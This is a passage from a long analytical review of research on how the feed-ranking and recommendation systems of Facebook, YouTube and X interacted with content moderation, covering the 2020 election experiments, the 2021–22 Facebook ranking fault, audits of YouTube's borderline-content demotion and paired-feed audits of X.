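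Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group had not received Facebook's normal feed, because the emergency measures had changed the ranking partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, so readers might conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation, when part of the reduction may have come from the emergency measures.

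To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which counts views of links shared at least 100 times. They classed a news source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, gave it a mixed, low or very low score for factual reporting. For each week of the year around the experiment, they calculated the share of all news views that went to untrustworthy sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, that share was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the drop as "at least 24%", which is firmer than the letter's wording.

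### How much the emergency measures explain

Bagchi and colleagues restate the original result as 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for only part of that gap. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the ranked feed's is 59. The drop lasted for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ranked share without them would have averaged about 68, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. Even if the measures had applied on all 91 days, removing their effect would leave a gap of 22%.

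This calculation is only a guide because it applies a figure for news links to everything in the feed. Still, it suggests that the measures widened an existing gap. Bagchi and colleagues claim only that the measures may explain "a considerable portion".

The 24% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a comparison over time with no control group, and the news itself changed after the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in false election stories could have affected their estimate. The figure is also a four-month average that includes about a month, from early December to 6 January, when Facebook had withdrawn several of the measures. If those measures caused the drop, the untrustworthy share should have risen again in that month, but the average can't show whether it did.

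Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), who used the same dataset in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, warn that its 100-share threshold and the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy can both bias results. The dataset also omits posts without links. An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found no substantial change in views for five prominent news outlets after the election, which is hard to reconcile with the employees' account of a spike. Bagchi and colleagues respond that they examined more than a thousand sources.

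In a reply quoted by Courthouse News, Guess and colleagues said they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook was running during the study. They stood by their conclusions and noted that they had warned in the original article that a different ranking might give different results. That warning is fair, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking had changed during the experiment. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced its changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

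The experiment still shows that Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed during those three months, but not how large the difference is in ordinary times. The objection matters more for the finding on polarisation. If Facebook's usual ranking polarises people and the emergency version does so less, a comparison made partly with the emergency version could miss some of the effect. The finding also may not hold for other platforms, since Gauthier and colleagues later found shifts in political opinion in an experiment on X's feed.

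In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, another study from the same project, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) followed about a billion individual posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers had rated it, or matching content, false. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, daily views of misinformation fell from about 50 million in early July to nearly zero just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again in the second half of November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures.

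The December rise is good evidence that the measures had been working, because there is no obvious electoral reason for misinformation to return five weeks after the vote. But misinformation had started to decline in July, and the first period of intense measures that the researchers could identify began on 9 October. They suspect that Facebook made other changes it never disclosed. The academics asked Meta for more details but did not get them.

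### Removing untrustworthy sources from the feed

In July 2026 the project published an experiment with a much stronger intervention. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, first measured how much content Americans saw from pages, groups, websites and public Instagram accounts that repeatedly published misinformation. They then ran a trial during the election that reduced some volunteers' exposure to these sources by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

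Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney who was not involved in the research, reports further figures in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The exposure data covered 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. For the median user, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of the content seen on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

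The trial had nearly 16,000 participants, and for three months posts from these sources were removed from the feeds of half of them. The researchers measured ten outcomes on each platform, including polarisation, trust in the media, belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

The null result is less surprising given that the trial removed only about three of the 250 posts that a typical participant saw each day. In another of the project's experiments, people who left Facebook entirely for six weeks showed no significant change in polarisation, so a larger effect from removing three posts a day would have been strange. An effect seems most plausible among heavy users of untrustworthy sources, but the estimates for them are the least precise. The emergency measures had also improved the control group's feeds, which made the difference between the groups smaller.

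The University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* quotes Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the authors, as saying that people who see such content already hold strong views and may seek it out. She also says the project's research shows that algorithms greatly change what people see and do without influencing their political opinions. The experiments support her claim about what people see and do for 2020. Her claim about opinions depends on trials that lasted three months at most, during an election in which many voters had already made up their minds.

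The exposure figures matter more than the null result for the conflict between ranking and moderation. Sources that Facebook's fact-checkers had identified dominated the political feeds of millions of people. Ranking may have overridden moderation less than this suggests, because many of these sources may have been under no penalty when people saw their posts. González-Bailón and colleagues explain that the project's data count a page or group as untrustworthy if fact-checkers had rated two of its posts false at any time between August 2018 and February 2021. Facebook penalised a page only if it received two such strikes within 90 days, and a group only after three.

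The 70% reduction shows that a platform can sharply limit this content. Doing so has become harder in the United States because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. According to UTS, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there and that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably.

### The ranking fault of 2021–22

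In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The software should have been demoting posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught sharing false content, but it was distributing those posts more widely, and views of them rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

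These details come from an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The fault also stopped Facebook from properly demoting probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. It did not affect the removal of posts that broke Facebook's rules. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that "integrity risks" might have affected up to half of all News Feed views. A view was at risk if the fault could have affected what appeared. Most posts in a feed are not candidates for demotion, so the estimate does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 views were at risk, that 10 of those would normally have been of demoted posts, and that the fault raised this number by 30%. People would then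 have seen 3 extra harmful posts per 1,000 views.

Osborne confirmed the fault and said that Meta had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", with small and temporary increases in its internal metrics. In a longer statement, printed in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. Meta said the fault had affected only a very small number of views, because the overwhelming majority of posts are not eligible for demotion, and that its other protections, including labels and removals, had stayed in place.

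This is a reasonable answer to anyone who misreads "half of all views", but it doesn't address the 30% figure, which concerns the accounts that Facebook meant to demote. People outside the company couldn't check the answer either. Protocol pointed out that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts, to new users, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine could equally have caused a rise in violent content in the company's public reports. Meta never published the number of extra views.

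The fault is still useful evidence because nobody at Facebook had decided to weaken the demotions. When they weakened, posts from known offenders gained views, as one would expect if demotion had been offsetting the boost those posts got from engagement ranking.

If the fault had switched off these accounts' demotion completely, the 30% rise in views would mean that the demotion normally cut their views by about 23%. If the fault affected only half of their views, the cut would be about 38%. Both are far below the "up to 80% to 90%" reduction in engagement that Stimson described to British MPs. Lifting an 80% cut would multiply views by five. The figures may be compatible, since the fault may have weakened demotions without removing them, and the penalty for a repeat offender's account may be milder than the one for a post rated false. But the fault is not evidence that Facebook's demotions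 usually keep such content from being seen.

### Vaccine content that persisted despite removals

Even removal, which is stronger than any demotion, can fail to reduce a kind of content overall. Facebook repeatedly removed vaccine misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, but a 2023 study led by David Broniatowski found that this had at best a modest effect. According to *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026), the study found that vaccine-sceptical content became more misleading and more likely to appear in users' feeds despite the removals.

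They attribute this to Facebook's "architecture", meaning the kinds of accounts that exist and how they connect. Facebook has pages, groups and personal profiles, and users can move material between them. If Facebook removes a page, its followers can carry on in a group or repost the same claims to friends. By their explanation, changing the ranking would have helped little, because motivated people had other ways to reach each other.

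Saeed and colleagues simulated four types of platform and switched each from a chronological feed to one ranked by popularity. The average quality of what users saw, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose slightly from 0.41 to 0.48 on the Facebook-like platform but fell from 0.38 to 0.03 on the TikTok-like one. However, the simulated users reshared a post only if it met their own standard of quality, which tied popularity to quality in a way that may not hold on real platforms. The simulation also had no moderation, so it can't show why Facebook's removals failed.

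Poor detection is another possible reason. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading vaccine content had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged.

The 2020 election data offer some support for the architectural explanation. González-Bailón and colleagues found that personal profiles started 89% of the widely reshared posts that fact-checkers rated false, and that these posts spread mainly through long chains of friends. At the time, Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders applied to pages and groups but not to ordinary users, which the researchers consider the simplest explanation for the pattern. Facebook extended the penalties to individual users in 2021. If false posts stopped spreading mainly through chains of friends after that change, that would suggest the gap in enforcement had mattered more than the architecture.

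## YouTube: test accounts against records of real viewing

YouTube chooses recommendations by comparing a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, whereas Facebook's feed depends on what a user's friends share. The recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up next" list beside the current video. Auditors disagree about whether they lead people to extreme or false videos. Much of the disagreement arises because some auditors use test accounts that follow recommendations automatically, while others record what real people choose to watch.

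### The borderline policy of 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could "misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos would stay up, search could still return them, and the recommender could still offer them to the channel's subscribers.

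Up to nine outside evaluators rate each video in a sample, and doctors judge some medical claims. YouTube uses the ratings to train classifiers that it applies to the whole site. In a 2021 description of the system, YouTube wrote that it demotes any video classified as borderline, and that it can put its responsibility to society ahead of clicks, watch time and likes.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, reported that Americans' watch time of borderline videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70% on average between January and the four weeks ending on 14 October. The figure excludes viewing that came through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline videos in January, 40 of them from non-subscribed recommendations. A 70% drop would remove 28 hours, so total viewing would fall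 by 28% if other viewing stayed the same.

YouTube also disputes that engagement and moderation conflict much. In 2021 it said it had seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and it claimed that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the earth is round. That comparison is weak evidence, because by then YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for more than two years.

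### An outside check on conspiracy videos

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tracked the policy from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommendations that followed it. They were not logged in, so YouTube had no viewing history to work from. A classifier estimated from the title, description, transcript and comments whether each of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos promoted a conspiracy theory. When it flagged a video, it was right 78% of the time.

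The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018, fell to 3% by early June 2019, and then rose again. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated the share with more weight on recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see. By that measure, conspiratorial recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the policy.

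The 40% and YouTube's 70% can both be right, since the 40% measures recommendations shown, the 70% measures hours watched, and some conspiracy videos may not be borderline by YouTube's definition. YouTube's before-and-after figure could not show a rebound. January 2019 was also close to the peak of a boom in conspiracy videos, so some of the fall might have happened without the policy.

Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the rebound: video makers had learned to evade the demotion, YouTube had replaced manual decisions with automated ones, or it had relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Engagement would have overridden moderation only if YouTube relaxed its criteria to protect engagement, and the data don't show which of the three explanations is correct.

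The pattern across channels points more towards YouTube having demoted some channels but not others. Ten channels that together had supplied over 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Over the same period, the combined share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Demotion seems to have worked very well on the channels YouTube applied it to.

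### Training a test account

An auditor can train a test account by having it watch selected videos before collecting its recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit that used 100,000 accounts trained this way. Each account was assigned one of five political leanings, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos of that leaning for 30 seconds each.

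They estimated a video's leaning from the people who had tweeted it. If R is the number of prominent right-wing figures those people followed, and L the number of prominent left-wing ones, then

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

If the people who tweeted a video followed 90 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the video scores 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. A score of 0.6 or higher counts as very right.

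After training, each account recorded its homepage, then started from one of the training videos and followed the Up next recommendations for 20 steps. The first video on the homepage matched the account's leaning 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and 58% for very-left ones. The average slant of matching videos barely changed as the account followed the recommendations, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

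Haroon and colleagues also checked the trail against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Still, 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one, since small rates add up over a long trail. With an independent 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would encounter such a channel.

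The lists came from other researchers and included "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" channels as well as QAnon and white identitarian ones. YouTube had no stated reason to demote many of these channels, so these encounters are not evidence that engagement ranking overrode moderation. Watching half a minute of each video is also a weak signal to a recommender that uses watch time.

Audits using test accounts also differ on which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found that accounts trained on an even mix of very-left and very-right videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) describes an audit published in PNAS Nexus in which the recommender moved accounts away from far-right content faster than from far-left content. The two results may be compatible, since a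 recommender could offer more right-wing videos overall and still drop the most extreme ones quickly.

### Testing the topics YouTube named

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) studied misinformation, which is closer to what YouTube's own policy covers. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, they ran 50 test-account sessions in March 2021, ten on each of five conspiracy theories. In each session, an account watched 40 videos promoting the theory, for up to 30 minutes each, and then 40 videos debunking it. Annotators scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted the theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. The table gives the average score for the top ten recommendations.

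| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine recommendations became significantly worse after the test accounts watched videos promoting the theories. The share of 9/11 recommendations that promoted the theory rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero.

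The 9/11 result is the best evidence from these audits that viewing history can outweigh YouTube's demotion, because YouTube named false claims about 9/11 as an example of what it would recommend less. It isn't proof, since nobody outside YouTube knows whether its classifier had flagged these videos. Faddoul and colleagues had found few 9/11 conspiracy videos, but they used no viewing history. Perhaps the demotion kept such videos away from newcomers but was much less effective for people who already watched them.

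Tomlein and colleagues also repeated parts of an audit that Hussein, Juneja and Mitra had carried out in mid-2019. They expected improvement but found no significant change overall. Recommendations about the moon landing had improved, but those about vaccines had worsened, with videos promoting misinformation up from 1% to 8% and videos debunking it down from 29% to 9%. They suspect this was partly because the pandemic had brought many new videos. The comparison is weak evidence about the 2019 policy as a whole, because the policy was already in force by the middle of that year and conspiratorial recommendations had just reached their low point in Faddoul and colleagues' data.

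Unlike recommendations, search results did not get worse on any of the five topics when accounts watched conspiracy videos. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit with real users, also found that YouTube's search results contained more videos opposing election misinformation than supporting it.

### What real viewers did

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) reviewed the existing research in *Systematic review* and concluded that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". To study how many people take those pathways, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, installed a browser extension on the computers of 1,181 American volunteers between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos they opened, the recommendations YouTube showed beside each one, and whether they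 subscribed to the channel.

Chen and colleagues used existing expert lists to class 290 channels as extremist, including former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 as "alternative", a milder group that includes Joe Rogan's. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 15% watched any alternative one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. About half of all visits to extremist and alternative videos came from outside YouTube.

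The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", cases in which the recommender took someone somewhere more extreme than they had asked to go. They added one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
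| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions.

These figures are low partly because the definition is strict. Someone the recommender had drawn in before 2019 and who had subscribed by 2020 counts as a willing subscriber. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures a lower bound. Subscriptions also explain only some of the recommendations. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel received 44.7% of all recommendations to extremist videos, so more than half went to people who subscribed to none. There were so many non-subscribers that each still saw very few.

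YouTube's policy is weakest by design for subscribers. The 2019 announcement put their preferences first by expressly allowing borderline videos to keep appearing in their recommendations. Subscribers supplied 54.7% of the views of the extremist channels they followed, and 41.1% of the recommendations shown next to an extremist video led to another extremist channel. Some of these views and recommendations may have involved videos that YouTube considered borderline.

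### Counterfactual bots

Records of real viewing can't show what the same person would have watched by leaving every choice to the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined these records with test accounts to find out. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

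For each history, four logged-in test accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The other three let the recommender decide. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored each channel from left to right and compared the accounts:

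$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the person's path} - \text{partisanship of the recommender's path}$$

The result was positive for all three rules, meaning that real viewing was more partisan than the recommender's path. It would have been negative if the recommender were pulling people to the far right. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. The two paths differed little for people who watched centrist channels. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

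Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Test accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. The sidebar had stopped showing far-right videos after 30 to 40 moderate ones, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage take even longer to adjust but made no difference to the sidebar.

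This is the strongest design of the group, but the real person's 120 videos included some that YouTube had recommended, so they don't show what someone would watch without a recommender. The comparison does show that heavy far-right viewers choose more partisan videos than the recommender would have played for them. Random picks from the sidebar also reveal little about the most extreme item there. If three of 30 suggestions are far right, a random picker chooses one a tenth of the time, but a committed viewer can choose one every time.

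The partisanship score doesn't measure falsehood or hate, so the experiment can't directly test the demotion of borderline content. The researchers note that they ran it after YouTube's 2019 changes, used only desktop pages, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### The amplification paradox

Real viewers don't end up watching fringe videos, even when test accounts find that the recommender favours them. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) call this the amplification paradox and offer an explanation based on a simulation in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the counterfactual bots paper.

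The simulated platform has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Centrist videos appeal to many users, while far-right videos appeal strongly to a few. At each step, the recommender finds the ten users whose watch histories are most similar to the viewer's and suggests 20 videos that those users watched.

In one version, the viewer picks at random from the suggestions, as a blind test account does. Far-right and far-left videos become more common as the session goes on, wherever the viewer started. If the viewer starts with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps, in a catalogue that is 12.5% far-right.

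In the other version, the viewer tends to pick the videos that appeal to them most. A centrist who is offered a far-right video usually skips it, and the recommender learns from that choice and rarely suggests such videos. Viewers watched no more extreme content than they would have picked from the full catalogue by taste alone, and on average they watched less.

The baseline here is what a viewer would choose from the catalogue on their own, whereas most audits of Facebook and X use a chronological feed. If far-right videos make up 25% of what a viewer would choose unaided and 20% of what they watch, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the recommender has reduced that share, even if a chronological feed would have shown none.

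The simulation's result depends on few people wanting the videos, not on the videos being political, so videos on Japanese carpentry would behave the same way. The researchers call the model something like an "existence proof" because it shows that the two kinds of finding can both be true, but not that YouTube works this way. They tried only one set of values and kept viewers' tastes fixed. If watching recommended videos changes what people like, which is the usual fear about radicalisation, the reassuring result might not hold.

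*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports an experiment with real people that bears on that assumption. Researchers built their own video site and gave about 9,000 participants either slanted or balanced recommendations. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, the recommendations had little effect on political beliefs and behaviour. The experiment tested only short exposure on a purpose-built site, so it can't show what years of watching would do.

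### The "not interested" buttons

Viewers can also tell YouTube directly what they don't want. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how much this feedback changes YouTube's recommendations. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback depending on the volunteer's group, and sent none in the control group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

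The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations compared with the control group. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls, which do not block whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is fair for "Don't recommend channel", since Mozilla counted similar videos from other channels as failures of the button although the user had rejected only one channel. It is less convincing for "Not interested", which most people would expect to reduce similar videos by more than a ninth. Mozilla's result shows other signals outweighing a user's explicit request, but it is not an override because the rejections come from users rather than from YouTube.

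### Looser moderation and newer audits

YouTube's rules have changed since most of these audits. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that the company had told moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they were in the public interest. Up to half of such a video could now break the rules, up from a quarter. The recommender can therefore still suggest videos that moderators would once have removed, which makes demotion more important.

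For that reason, the older percentages describe only the period when the data were collected, which was late 2020 for Chen and colleagues' 3% and early 2023 for the counterfactual bots. The finding most likely to still hold is that subscriptions and outside links bring committed viewers to extremist channels, because it depends more on the audience than on the ranking. The finding that other people rarely encounter these channels is less certain, because it depends on how strongly YouTube demotes the channels and how many it leaves up.

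Recently published audits can use older data. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, examines what YouTube's French news section recommended during the 2022 presidential campaign. Other new audits address gaps in older designs. Most earlier test accounts browsed only YouTube, while real users also visit other sites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), test accounts read 20 news articles elsewhere on the web before returning to YouTube's homepage, to test whether browsing outside the site affects recommendations.

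*Empire Amplifier* (2026) used test accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan with the language set to Kyrgyz. Nearly all the evidence above concerns the United States, where YouTube first introduced its policy of demoting borderline videos and had English-speaking evaluators to train its classifiers. There is little reason to assume that the policy works equally well in a language with far fewer speakers.

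The main audits also predate the dominance of short videos or leave them out. On Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, viewers swipe to start the next video instead of choosing from a list. TikTok and Instagram have similar feeds, which auditors have also tested with automated accounts. An account that plays whatever comes next imitates a Shorts viewer more realistically than it does someone choosing from YouTube's homepage, though a real person can still swipe away within a second.

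## X: ranked feeds compared with chronological feeds

The main audits of X cover 2023 and 2024, when every user could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Researchers could therefore run paired-feed audits, which collect both feeds for the same person at the same moment. X was called Twitter until July 2023.

Pairing each person's ranked and chronological feeds matters because people follow very different accounts. Suppose someone who follows political campaigners finds six angry posts in the top ten of the ranked feed and five in the chronological one, while someone who follows cooks finds two and one. Comparing the first person's ranked feed with the second's chronological feed would suggest that ranking adds five angry posts, whereas comparing each person's own two feeds shows that it adds one.

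### Anger, and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit that compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users, recruited through a crowd-working site in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts of their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts the participant followed.

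Participants then answered questions about every post from both feeds, shuffled together. They judged which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was and whether it attacked the author's political opponents. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

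| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger, all posts | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 SD |

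In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards opponents. In the chronological feed, the figures were 52% and 38%. Both were about 1.2 times as common in the ranked feed, so ranking moderately increased anger that was already common among the accounts people had chosen to follow.

Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall but liked its political posts less. Milli and colleagues contrast this with Twitter's internal experiments, in which ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Participants also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that companies keep the rankings that bring people back.

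The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, and the results were similar. This makes it less likely that the findings come from partisans misreading their opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit compared the feeds at a single point in time.

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the same posts. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more like it. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. Its posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping posts by the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained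 about as common.

With only three possible scores, ties must have been frequent, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers broke them. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side. Both versions chose from a limited set of posts, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform could draw on far more posts, including civil ones from the other side.

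### Replies to posts that people dislike

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest why ranking might favour posts people don't want. In September and October 2024, they collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American users, recruited with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant filled in a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each feed for the same values and compared the scores with each person's answers.

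Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's values, while the posts that ranking amplified tended to clash with them. Three of the researchers describe this in an article that Stuff, a South African technology site, republished from The Conversation. Ranking was most likely to amplify posts that favoured tradition, obedience to rules and a secure society, and most likely to reduce the reach of posts about care for others, reliability and the environment.

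The researchers attribute the clash to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the posts that X amplified resembled those people had replied to. A user who cares about the environment might like twenty posts about conservation and write one furious reply to a post mocking it. If the ranking learns more from the reply than from the likes, the user will see more posts that mock conservation.

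Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says the researchers found that people engage more with content they disagree with. This overstates the finding, because the researchers' article reports plenty of engagement with posts people agree with and finds the disagreement in replies.

The article calls X's heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun". Ziv Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that there "does seem to be some evidence" that the ranking learns more from replies. His caution is right, because the study was observational and nobody changed the weight of replies to see what happened.

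Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who answered that X had once favoured replies but no longer did, and that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. He wrote that X had multiplied that prediction by 15 for friends' posts the previous month, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Such a change could reduce ragebait without penalising any angry post, because higher scores for friends' posts push strangers' posts down the feed. The audit's data are almost two years older than the change, so they can't be used to test Bier's figure.

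The amplified posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. In the article, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that he would need more research to know the reason, and that X might contain more right-wing content. The ranking could also contribute if it promoted tradition, rules and security to everyone. Conservatives tend to rate these values highly, so such a feed would clash more with Democrats' values even if nobody replied to posts.

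One possible remedy is to ask people for their values and rank their feeds by the answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set the weight of each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein acknowledges that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". The alternative feed built by Milli and colleagues raised the same risk.

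### Seven weeks with ranking on or off

A paired-feed audit measures what each feed contains, but not how months of use affect people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared feeds and also ran a randomised experiment without X's cooperation. They paid American X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

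Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore tested the effect of switching ranking on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

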